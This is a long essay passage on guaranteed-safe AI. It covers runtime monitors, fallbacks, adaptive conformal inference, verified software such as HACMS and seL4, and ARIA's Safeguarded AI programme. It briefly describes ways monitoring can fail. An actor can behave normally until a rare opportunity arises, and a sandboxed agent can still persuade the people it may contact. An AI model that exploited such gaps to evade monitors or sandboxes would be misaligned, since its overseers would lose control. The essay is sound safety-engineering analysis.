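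Dalrymple and colleagues include this idea in one of their examples, an AI system that translates computer programs from one language to another. Its world model contains a threat model of what an attacker can and cannot do. For software, this is probably the best available answer to strategic behaviour, because computing steps can be counted and the proof does not depend on guessing the attacker's plan. It works less well against an opponent who persuades people, because persuasion has no comparable unit to count.

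A computational limit also depends on what mathematicians know at the time, because a faster algorithm can make an old limit wrong. For example, some proofs rest on the exponential time hypothesis. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT problems with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n, would disprove that hypothesis.

Most cryptography in use does not rely on this hypothesis. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but methods much faster than exponential were already known for factoring, and engineers choose key lengths with those methods in mind. Standard security definitions require only that no attack runs in polynomial time, and a 2^o(n) algorithm may be much slower than that. Such an algorithm also would not by itself let anyone break a 128-bit cipher, because 2^o(n) describes only how running time grows for very large problems. An engineer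 would have to calculate the number of steps for that cipher.

Some theoretical work on very fast cryptography makes an assumption that does depend on the hypothesis, which is that a circuit of size proportional to n can compute a function that takes exponential time to reverse. Reversing such a function can be written as a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to n, so the assumption fails if the hypothesis is false. Some proofs that exact problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) take exponential time also depend on hypotheses of this kind. Newer encryption schemes use approximate versions of these problems, which those proofs do not cover, and losing a proof that a problem is hard does not give an attacker a way to solve it.

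A guarantee that assumes limits on an opponent's capabilities should specify the hard problem it relies on, the number of steps it allows the opponent, the channels it assumes the opponent can use, and the date someone last checked all three.

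## Monitoring the model in use and falling back when it fails

An assumption can become false after it has been checked. Engineers who don't fully trust an error bound often add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model. They pair it with a fallback, a simpler controller or safe state that the system switches to when observations stop fitting. For example, the carriage's computer could time every command and cut the gain from 10 to 2 as soon as one takes longer than 0.1 s.

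### Monitor, switch and backup

Smith and Doyle suggested in 1992 that engineers run the invalidation test continuously on a working plant. A slow rise in the modelling error or noise needed to explain the latest data may mean that the plant is wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean that a part has failed.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, which many control systems use to act on such a warning. An unverified complex controller normally runs the plant. When a monitor detects that the plant is about to violate a safety limit, a switch hands control to a verified backup. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The complex controller can be a neural network, because the safety proof covers only the monitor, the switch and the backup.

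Dalrymple and colleagues want a similar arrangement for guaranteed-safe AI. If observations suggest that the world model is inaccurate, the surrounding system disables the AI and switches to a trustworthy backup. Switching off the controller of a moving car without a replacement would be dangerous, so their self-driving car example has two specifications. The full set of driving rules applies in the scenarios that the main world model describes, and a smaller core specification applies everywhere else. The backup has its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors check whether the main model's assumptions still hold and switch to the backup before the car leaves the conditions those assumptions cover.

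ARIA's 2026 plan also includes runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defence. The monitor compares observations with the mathematical model and shows people any anomalies that may affect safety. For some physical systems, Ammann wants to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. This is the right approach, because even with a good monitor and a good backup, the system can still fail if it switches to the backup too late.

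### What has to be true for a fallback to work

A fallback prevents harm only under three conditions:

- The model's error shows in the observations before it causes harm.
- Detecting the error and switching take less time than the harm does.
- The fallback is safe under weaker assumptions, and those assumptions are true.

Smith and Doyle formally assume a version of the visibility condition, in which every modelling error that destabilises the loop affects the measured output. They call this reasonable for any model of a physical system. It is reasonable for the carriage, because the sensor will almost certainly detect ever wider swings, but it fails for the allergic patient if the monitor measures only the drug's concentration.

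False alarms are much easier to bound than missed ones, because they happen when the model is right and their probability can be computed from the model. Missed alarms happen when the model is wrong, usually in a way that nobody has described. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) guarantees a limit on false alarms over the whole run but assesses the monitor's accuracy only by experiment. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does bound missed alarms, using the sum of a chosen target rate, a term that shrinks as the calibration set grows, and the total variation distance between the faults in use and those in the calibration data. The developer cannot measure that distance for faults that have not happened yet.

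The fallback may also share a weakness with the system it replaces. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the decision to permit an action and the assumptions behind the fallback. For example, a dirty camera lens also impairs a backup that steers by the same camera.

### A timing budget for the carriage

Suppose the carriage runs at a gain of 10 and is swinging 1 cm to either side of its target when heavy network traffic raises the delay to 0.2 s. The swings then grow roughly as e^(0.86t), with t in seconds, so the carriage hits a wall 20 cm from the target after about 3.5 s.

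The monitor raises an alarm after 1.6 s, when the swings reach 4 cm. Switching to a gain of 2 takes another 0.1 s, and commands sent before the switch keep driving the carriage for a further 0.2 s. The fallback therefore takes effect after 1.9 s, when the swings reach about 5 cm on each side. It then brings the carriage to rest, because a gain of 2 is stable for any constant delay below about 0.78 s.

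The table repeats the calculation for longer delays and for a less sensitive monitor.

| New delay | Time to reach the wall with no fallback | Largest swing, alarm at 4 cm | Largest swing, alarm at 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3.5 s | 5 cm | 16 cm |
| 0.5 s | 1.8 s | 11 cm | Hits the wall |
| 1.0 s | 2.2 s | Hits the wall | Hits the wall |

With a delay of 0.5 s, the swings grow twice as fast and the old commands last longer, so only the sensitive monitor is quick enough. With a delay of 1 s, a gain of 2 is unstable too, so no alarm can help.

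Published timings often don't show whether a monitor responds soon enough to prevent harm. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) requires deciding, checking and enforcing to fit within one control period. This ensures that the monitor keeps up with the controller, but an alarm can arrive within the period and still be too late. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) gives figures for a robot arm that performs ten actions a second. The monitor finished its calculation within 28 ms in 95 per cent of cases, well inside the 100 ms available. But it triggers a new plan only after a mismatch persists, so the safety budget has to allow for the full delay before the arm abandons outdated actions, which is about 400 ms by the paper's timing model.

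The rule for switching usually depends on a model as well. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the system predicts which states a backup controller can still recover from. The method stayed safe in simulation, but on real hardware the researchers had to adjust how far ahead it predicts to add a safety margin for unmodelled dynamics.

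### Late alarms and false alarms

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how often an alarm could have helped. They saved the state of simulated robot-arm runs at regular intervals, then restored each saved state and tried different responses, running 128,340 continuations in total. One robot policy failed 66 times on a set of altered tasks. By a cautious estimate, 14 of those failures included a moment when carrying on had at least an even chance of success. Allowing a scripted recovery movement as an alternative raised the number to 34. In the other 32, by the same estimate, neither response had an even chance, whenever the alarm came.

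A more sensitive monitor gives earlier alarms but also more false ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated when stopping and restarting the task saves time overall. Even if a monitor stopped every failing attempt at once, it would save time only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts. None of the real monitors did better than never intervening. But all the failures in these simulations were attempts that ran out of time. If a failure could injure someone, a much higher rate of false alarms would be worth accepting.

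### Harm that gives no warning

Suppose an AI system prescribes a combination of drugs to 50 new patients a day. The combination damages the kidneys, but blood tests show this only after six weeks. Until then, every measured drug concentration matches the model's prediction. By the first abnormal test, 2,100 patients have started the treatment, and the hospital cannot undo the damage even if it stops prescribing the combination within a minute.

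Even when harm shows at once, a single case may be weak evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts serious reactions in 1 per cent of patients and the true rate is 3 per cent. For each new patient, the monitor divides the probability of the outcome at a 3 per cent rate by its probability at a 1 per cent rate, and it keeps a running product of these ratios, starting at 1. If the model is right, the product has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, by the same argument as for the Bayesian harm bound, so an alarm set at 100 is unlikely to be false. If the true rate is 3 per cent, the product takes about 350 patients to reach 100, and about ten of them have a serious reaction, where the model predicted three or four. Waiting that long may be acceptable if the reaction is a rash, but not if it is fatal.

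Some actions cannot be undone, such as publishing instructions for making a pathogen. A check can help only before such an action, and predicting the consequences then requires the same world model whose accuracy is in doubt. An actor who behaves normally until a rare opportunity arises also gives the monitor no warning.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a system can adjust its safety margin after every observation. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a simple rule for this that does not require exchangeable data. The user chooses a target α for the share of misses, which are steps where the model's error exceeds the current limit. At step t, the limit is the value that a share αₜ of past errors exceeded. The rule then updates that share:

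αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ and so raises the next limit. A step without a miss lowers the limit slightly.

If αₜ falls below 0, the limit becomes infinite and the next step cannot be a miss. If αₜ rises above 1, the next step always counts as a miss. So αₜ never goes below −λ or above 1 + λ, and adding up all the updates shows that the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

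(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λT).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of how much share prices would vary, with a target of 10 per cent. For four shares, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed rule drifted far from the target over two-year windows, while the adaptive rule stayed close to it. They picked those four from a set of twelve because the fixed rule clearly failed on them, but the adaptive rule did well on all twelve.

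*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the rule to a safety filter called ACoFi. A neural network scores each latent state by whether the system can still avoid failure from there. If the predicted score minus the current margin is too low, a learned safe policy takes over from the policy that pursues the task. After each step, the filter compares its prediction with a score based on the new observation and adjusts the margin.

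With their settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the formula gives 17/T. Over 600 steps, the miss rate is therefore between 17 and 23 per cent. Over the first 20 steps, the formula gives no useful upper limit.

It also doesn't limit the next error. Each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01, and each miss lowers it by 0.04. After 80 steps without a miss, αₜ has risen from 0.2 to 1 and the margin is close to zero. If conditions then change so that each error is larger than all earlier ones, 25 misses in a row can follow before the margin becomes infinite. The share of misses over those 105 steps is 24 per cent, well within the theorem's limit. At ten steps a second, the misses last 2.5 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 50 m.

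Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. It limits how often the learned score turns out worse than predicted, but they do not certify that the safe policy is safe. In their harder test, a simulated car had to reach goals and avoid obstacles using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps that the learned score rates unsafe | Goals reached |
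|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter did much better than the fixed one, with a similar drop in goals reached. But the middle column comes from the same learned score that the filter uses, so it doesn't measure how often the car hit something.

In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out another weakness of the standard rule, which they call severity-blindness. The rule makes the same correction after a near miss as after a catastrophe, so a series of severe violations can drive the system out of control faster than the margin grows. In their version, the correction grows with the harm. This should speed up recovery, but the guarantees still concern long-run averages, and the rule can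 respond to the first severe violation only after it happens.

### Re-estimating a world model's error during operation

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the same adaptive rule to rebuild an uncertainty set at every step. Its filter measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one an encoder infers from the new observation. It uses these errors to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, up to a maximum that comes from earlier runs. The radius starts at this maximum and shrinks only if the predictions prove accurate. The filter then searches the ball for the state with the worst safety score, and a safe policy takes over if that score is too low.

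They compared this filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi. LatentSafe uses the safety score without adjusting it, and UNISafe treats a state as unsafe when several networks' outputs for it disagree.

In the simplest test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The car hit an obstacle with the older filters but avoided it with the new one. ACoFi compares two learned scores, and both came from the same wrong model, so they showed no discrepancy for several steps. UNISafe's networks were all wrong in the same way, so their outputs agreed. A monitor needs to compare the model with something outside it, and only the new filter did so here.

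Next, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the model's natural errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. Cao and Bansal then made the errors worse by changing the model's time step or delaying its observations. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures because it often stopped the arm from finishing the task.

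Finally, they had a real arm replay recorded movements that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They ran 480 trials, testing each of four filters under three conditions with 20 failed and 20 successful recordings. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few of the failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the observations were ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

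These results make a good case for measuring the model's error directly. They do not guarantee safety, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, because the filter reacts to errors that have already happened. Their theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius, but the limit is very weak with the settings used for the real arm. In a ten-second run of 150 steps, there is at least a 75 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56 per cent of steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts making recovery movements that the calibration data lack.

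The fallback is also a weakness. The safe policy was trained in the same world model that the filter flags as unreliable, so it does not rest on weaker assumptions. It worked in these tests, perhaps because pulling an arm back is safe under almost any model, but few fallbacks are as simple on a motorway or a hospital ward.

### From the size of the error to its speed

Without a monitor, the carriage designer has to know that the delay never exceeds 0.1 s. With the monitor that responds at 4 cm, the designer only needs to know that the delay never exceeds 0.5 s and that the swings start small and take at least 1.8 s to reach the wall. The monitor replaces the prior bound on the model's error with a looser bound for the fallback and a new bound on the time to harm. This is often a good trade, because inertia and motor power limit how fast a machine can reach a dangerous state, and engineers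 can measure both.

Adaptive methods need similar knowledge. Gibbs and Candès find that the best λ depends on how fast the data change, which the user does not know in advance. Wu and colleagues assume that the prediction error never exceeds a constant M, which their algorithm uses as its most conservative margin. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring of AI risk, guarantees containment only if risk grows at a bounded rate and detection is responsive. It recommends that operators support these assumptions with evidence before relying on the numbers.

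Limited deployment periods also depend on a limit on how fast the real system can change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a fixed time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The proof is easier because it only has to cover that period. If the carriage's delay is 60 ms today and wear adds at most 1 ms a day, the delay stays below the certified 100 ms throughout a 30-day approval. But if a software update can double the delay overnight, it could reach 120 ms by the second day, while the approval is still in force.

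Renewal also has to include new measurements. Suppose a world model's error probability is at most ε at each step. Twelve monthly proofs against the same model leave the same total risk over the year as one annual proof, because the ε terms have the same sum. The risk falls only if someone tests the model against fresh data each month and withholds approval if the model fails the test.

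## Deciding which AI systems the pattern can cover

The strength of the guarantee a developer can defend depends largely on what the AI system affects. Testing a model of a motor against fresh data every month is routine, but doing the same for a model of a hospital is difficult. For an AI agent that can contact anyone on the internet, it is unclear what the test would measure. The table compares five cases.

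| | Verified software | DNA synthesiser that refuses listed sequences | Electricity-grid balancing | Drug supply-chain planner | General-purpose agent on the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | The code and a model of the processor | The order and the list, both as strings of letters | Equations for power flow and frequency | Stocks, demand and delivery times | None that predicts the agent's effects |
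| Best source of an error bound | The chip's specification and tests of the chip | None needed for the comparison; tests that the machine makes only what the software checked | Equipment ratings and a limit on sudden losses of power | Contracts and past records | None for its effects; the sandbox's code for its access |
| Events left out | Faulty chips, leaks through timing or power use | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list | Many failures with one cause | A factory closure, a new epidemic | Too many to list |
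| Strategic actors | Attackers who go round the code | Customers who disguise their orders | Hackers, electricity traders | Buyers who hoard | Anyone online, and perhaps the agent |
| Fallback | Isolate or restart the component | Refuse the order | Use reserves, then disconnect some customers | Buffer stock and a human planner | Cut off access, which cannot undo earlier actions |
| Strongest honest claim | The code meets its specification if the hardware behaves as modelled | The machine makes nothing that matches the list under the stated rule | Frequency stays within limits after any listed fault | No shortage if demand and delays stay within stated limits | The agent uses only permitted channels if the isolation holds |

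### Verified software under attack

Software suits the pattern best because a proof can apply directly to the instructions that will run. The carriage designer had to represent metal and electronics with an equation, and the equation left out the delay. A program is already a mathematical object, so any mismatch between model and reality lies in the hardware that runs it and in its surroundings.

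ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals also argues that someone attacking over a network can only send bits. If engineers specify everything the program may do and prove that no input makes it do anything else, this attacker has no vulnerability to exploit.

The best evidence for this comes from HACMS, the DARPA programme that put verified software on a helicopter. The programme began by giving professional attackers six weeks to examine each of its vehicles, and they found serious weaknesses in all of them (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves.

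The engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved three properties of the whole system: no message can make the software read or write memory it should not access; the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials; and every valid message that reaches it eventually takes effect. The attackers spent another six weeks trying to break in, with all the source code and design documents, and could not.

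In a later, harder test, the engineers added unverified camera software running on ordinary Linux and used a small verified kernel called seL4 to separate it from the critical code. They gave the attackers full administrator rights on the Linux side. During one flight the attackers destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working. The attackers also failed to break out of the Linux side on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots.

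A failed attack doesn't provide an error rate. But attacks of this kind had found flaws in every vehicle at the start, so the later failed attacks are considerable evidence of security. The seL4 result also applies directly to AI, because the isolated software could just as well have been a neural network that nobody understands.

HACMS still assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. Its proof about valid messages covers only those that arrive, not radio jamming. In its last phase, the programme relaxed one restriction by adding a verified geofence, which overrides any command that would take the helicopter out of a set area. Even malware installed by a disloyal mechanic or already inside a new camera could not make the helicopter leave that area. But a proof about the geofence's code does not cover a false position reading, just as the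 carriage's proof did not cover a shifted sensor.

Fisher and colleagues give an example of what happens when such an assumption is false. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in the hardware model, and the proof depended on both being correct. After about six years of processor time, he had found none of the errors in the verified part that he had found in every other compiler.

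### A synthesiser, a grid and a supply chain

The synthesiser's software can compare an order with a list exactly, so this step needs no error bound. Engineers still have to show that the machine makes the sequence the software checked and that nobody can change the order between the check and the synthesis, but these are ordinary engineering tasks. The fallback is also unusually good, because refusing an order is nearly always safe, though it may delay legitimate research.

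The resulting guarantee is strong but narrow, because it covers matches with a list, while the public cares about dangerous products. A biologist has to decide what belongs on the list and how close a match must be, and a determined customer will look for harmful orders that the rule allows. To describe the guarantee honestly, developers would therefore state the list, its date and the matching rule, and avoid the word "safe".

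A grid is a physical system, but people built it and engineers know its parts well. Its frequency falls when a power station fails, and the spinning generators that are still running slow the fall by giving up stored energy. Suppose they store enough to supply 30 GW for 4 s. If a station supplying 1.8 GW fails, a frequency of 50 Hz starts to fall at

50 × 1.8/(2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.38 Hz per second.

If a power station fails and the grid starts disconnecting customers at 48.8 Hz, a controller has about 3.2 s to replace the lost power. A battery that responds within 2 s is fast enough. If two such stations fail together, the controller has only 1.6 s, and some customers lose power.

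The size of the largest power station is a sound limit on the loss from one failure, but no equipment rating limits how many failures can happen together. For example, a software fault in one popular make of solar inverter could disconnect thousands of rooftop systems at once. The grid's stored energy also changes as solar panels replace spinning generators. So a grid operator can honestly guarantee the frequency after any fault on a written list, but has to review both the list and the model as the grid changes. This guarantee is valuable, and customers have further protection because disconnecting a few of them usually keeps the power on for the rest.

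The supply-chain planner depends much more on human decisions. Suppose a hospital uses at most 20 packs of a drug a day and deliveries take at most 14 days. If the planner reorders whenever stock falls to 280 packs, the hospital never runs out. But if the only factory closes and the next delivery takes 60 days, the hospital goes without the drug for 46 days. If doctors hear of the closure and start storing packs on their wards, the hospital runs out sooner.

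According to ARIA's programme page, one of its teams has prepared for this sort of planning by interviewing more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains. Interviews are a good way to find events that a model omits, but they don't show how long the next closure could last, so the planner's guarantee is still conditional on limits that come mostly from past records. Ammann describes the tools suited to such settings as certified decision support, whose recommendations carry guarantees relative to a formal model. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness, which is a sensible but weaker goal because a consistent model can still be wrong.

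### An agent with unknown dynamics

It is tempting to treat a general-purpose agent as just another plant to be controlled. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, propose doing so for deployed language models, which they call constrained dynamical systems. At each step the system has a state s, which includes the conversation so far and any tools in use. The model proposes an action a, such as a reply. Outside events ξ, such as the user's reaction, then help determine the next state, f(s, a, ξ). A guardrail should permit the action only if

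f(s, a, ξ) lies in the safe set for every ξ in Ξ,

where Ξ is the set of all outside events the guardrail allows for. In robust control's terms, Ξ is part of the uncertainty set, and the condition is a worst-case test.

This is better than a filter that checks each answer separately, because a series of individually acceptable answers can lead to harm. But the condition covers only the next step. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. The safe set must therefore exclude states from which harm is unavoidable, and identifying those states requires a good model of the dynamics.

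Ramnauth and colleagues write that in practice nobody fully knows either the dynamics f or the safe set, and that real guardrails rely on learned approximations of both. They built a guardrail of this kind and used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools, but they do not claim an absolute formal guarantee for it.

In one of their examples, a rule requires replies to score at least 0.50 for empathy when a user seems frustrated. With a tolerance of 0.05, a reply that scores 0.47 passes and one that scores 0.21 fails. They treat the shortfall as a distance from the boundary of acceptable behaviour, which would make it the counterpart of the carriage's relative error. But a guarantee would also need a limit on how wrong the score can be, and the example has none. If that limit were 0.1, the guardrail could ensure a true score of at least 0.50 by requiring a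 measured score of 0.60. However, nobody can check the limit, because no instrument measures true empathy.

They also describe learned approximations as inner or outer bounds on the true safe set. An inner bound contains only safe states, as a guarantee requires. Most classifiers are neither kind of bound, because they are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient.

Choosing Ξ for an agent that may email anyone raises the same problem as over-approximating a nurse's behaviour. If Ξ includes everything the recipients could do, no email passes the test. Any smaller set leaves out the behaviour of some people the agent may well email.

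A developer can still limit the agent's channels with a verified sandbox. Ramnauth and colleagues observe that guardrails tend to offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement with limited scope, and a verified sandbox is the second kind. It might let the agent read any web page, write to ten approved addresses and spend at most £100 a day. HACMS suggests that engineers can build such isolation. But like the hardware limit on the infusion pump, the sandbox does not stop the agent from persuading people, in this case the ten it can write to.

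### How ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build guarantees for physical systems but now starts with software. In the programme's 2024 thesis, David Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep those actions within an agreed specification. AI would help write the mathematical models and search for the proofs. Certification would rely on these models as the truth about what could happen, so they had to be the "root of trust", and teams of humans had to audit them.

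Dalrymple's criteria for applications were that the science be settled in outline, the relevant quantities be measurable, and small initial differences not swamp the prediction. Grid balancing meets these criteria fairly well, and an internet agent fails all of them. The thesis also listed weather prediction as a candidate, although it fails the third criterion because it is the textbook case of small differences that grow.

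The aim was also political. Dalrymple thought governments and companies could rationally agree to wait for AI with quantitative guarantees if they came to believe that it was less than 15 years away and would earn more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning effort. Its original call had set aside £18m for one non-profit organisation to do this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains the decision. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that he would probably not have selected any team. The money went to the programme's mathematical tools. As a first demonstration, he favoured a formally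 verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose control signals once travelled over dedicated wires but now often travel over the internet.

ARIA later cancelled its planned second round of cyber-physical projects too, but let the existing ones finish. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said faster progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann's May 2026 thesis also cites the lower likelihood of timely international consensus on gatekeepers. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

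None of these reasons is that error bounds proved unobtainable. ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, and Ammann keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. The change is therefore not good evidence against guarantees for physical systems. But the programme has not yet produced evidence for such guarantees either, because teams would have had to defend a model of a working physical system in the round that was cancelled.

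By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A rolling call for more teams opened on 4 September, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it and one to review the results. ARIA wants these attacks because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real routes of attack, and trusted components may rest on assumptions that fail in use. The attackers have only one week, compared with six for the HACMS attackers, but they can watch the work throughout and will use AI.

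AI may well make proofs take much less work than the one for seL4, which took 11 person-years for about 10,000 lines of code, according to Fisher and colleagues. Ammann notes that as proofs scale up, trust in them depends increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' goal as languages that can "soundly over approximate" many domains. Anyone using such a language to state an error bound would still have to establish the bound by other means.

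### Partial guarantees and false confidence

A guarantee that covers only part of a system can still be very useful. The HACMS engineers protected a whole aircraft without verifying all of its software, because the verified parts limited the damage the unverified parts could do. Fisher and colleagues compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. ARIA similarly argues that removing whole classes of cyberattack lets defenders concentrate on the others and makes breaking in harder.

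According to ARIA's call, attacks on software alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The other 60 to 70 per cent involves phishing, other deception or tampering with suppliers, and perfect proofs for all software would not reduce it. Some attackers who could no longer break the code would also switch to deceiving people, so the total saving would be less than 30 to 40 per cent, though still very large.

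A guarantee can create false confidence when people remember it but forget its conditions. A security expert at DARPA said the verified quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". That may have been true, but someone with a radio jammer could still have cut it off from its operator. Fisher and colleagues themselves warn that unreasonable assumptions can make formal results useless.

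Confidence in a proof also changes behaviour. Suppose a water company has one pumping station on the internet, and a verified firewall lowers the yearly chance of a break-in from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Because of the proof, the company connects 30 stations in the same way. If break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is now about 3 per cent a year, higher than the original 2 per cent. If they all depend on one undiscovered flaw in the firewall's hardware, the chance is still 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who finds the flaw can break into all 30 stations.

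On balance, the case for partial guarantees is stronger, because the company could have kept its single connection and been 20 times safer. The harm came from using the proof to justify new risks it did not cover. A developer can make this mistake less likely by stating the exclusions in the same sentence as the claim, and an operator can avoid it by keeping the old safeguards until separate evidence shows they are unnecessary.

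The proof must also be about the system the operator installs. Ammann points out that people who receive a proof from someone else need good reason to believe it is about the system they have. If a water company checked every line of a proof for version 4 of the firewall but then installed version 5, it would have no guarantee.
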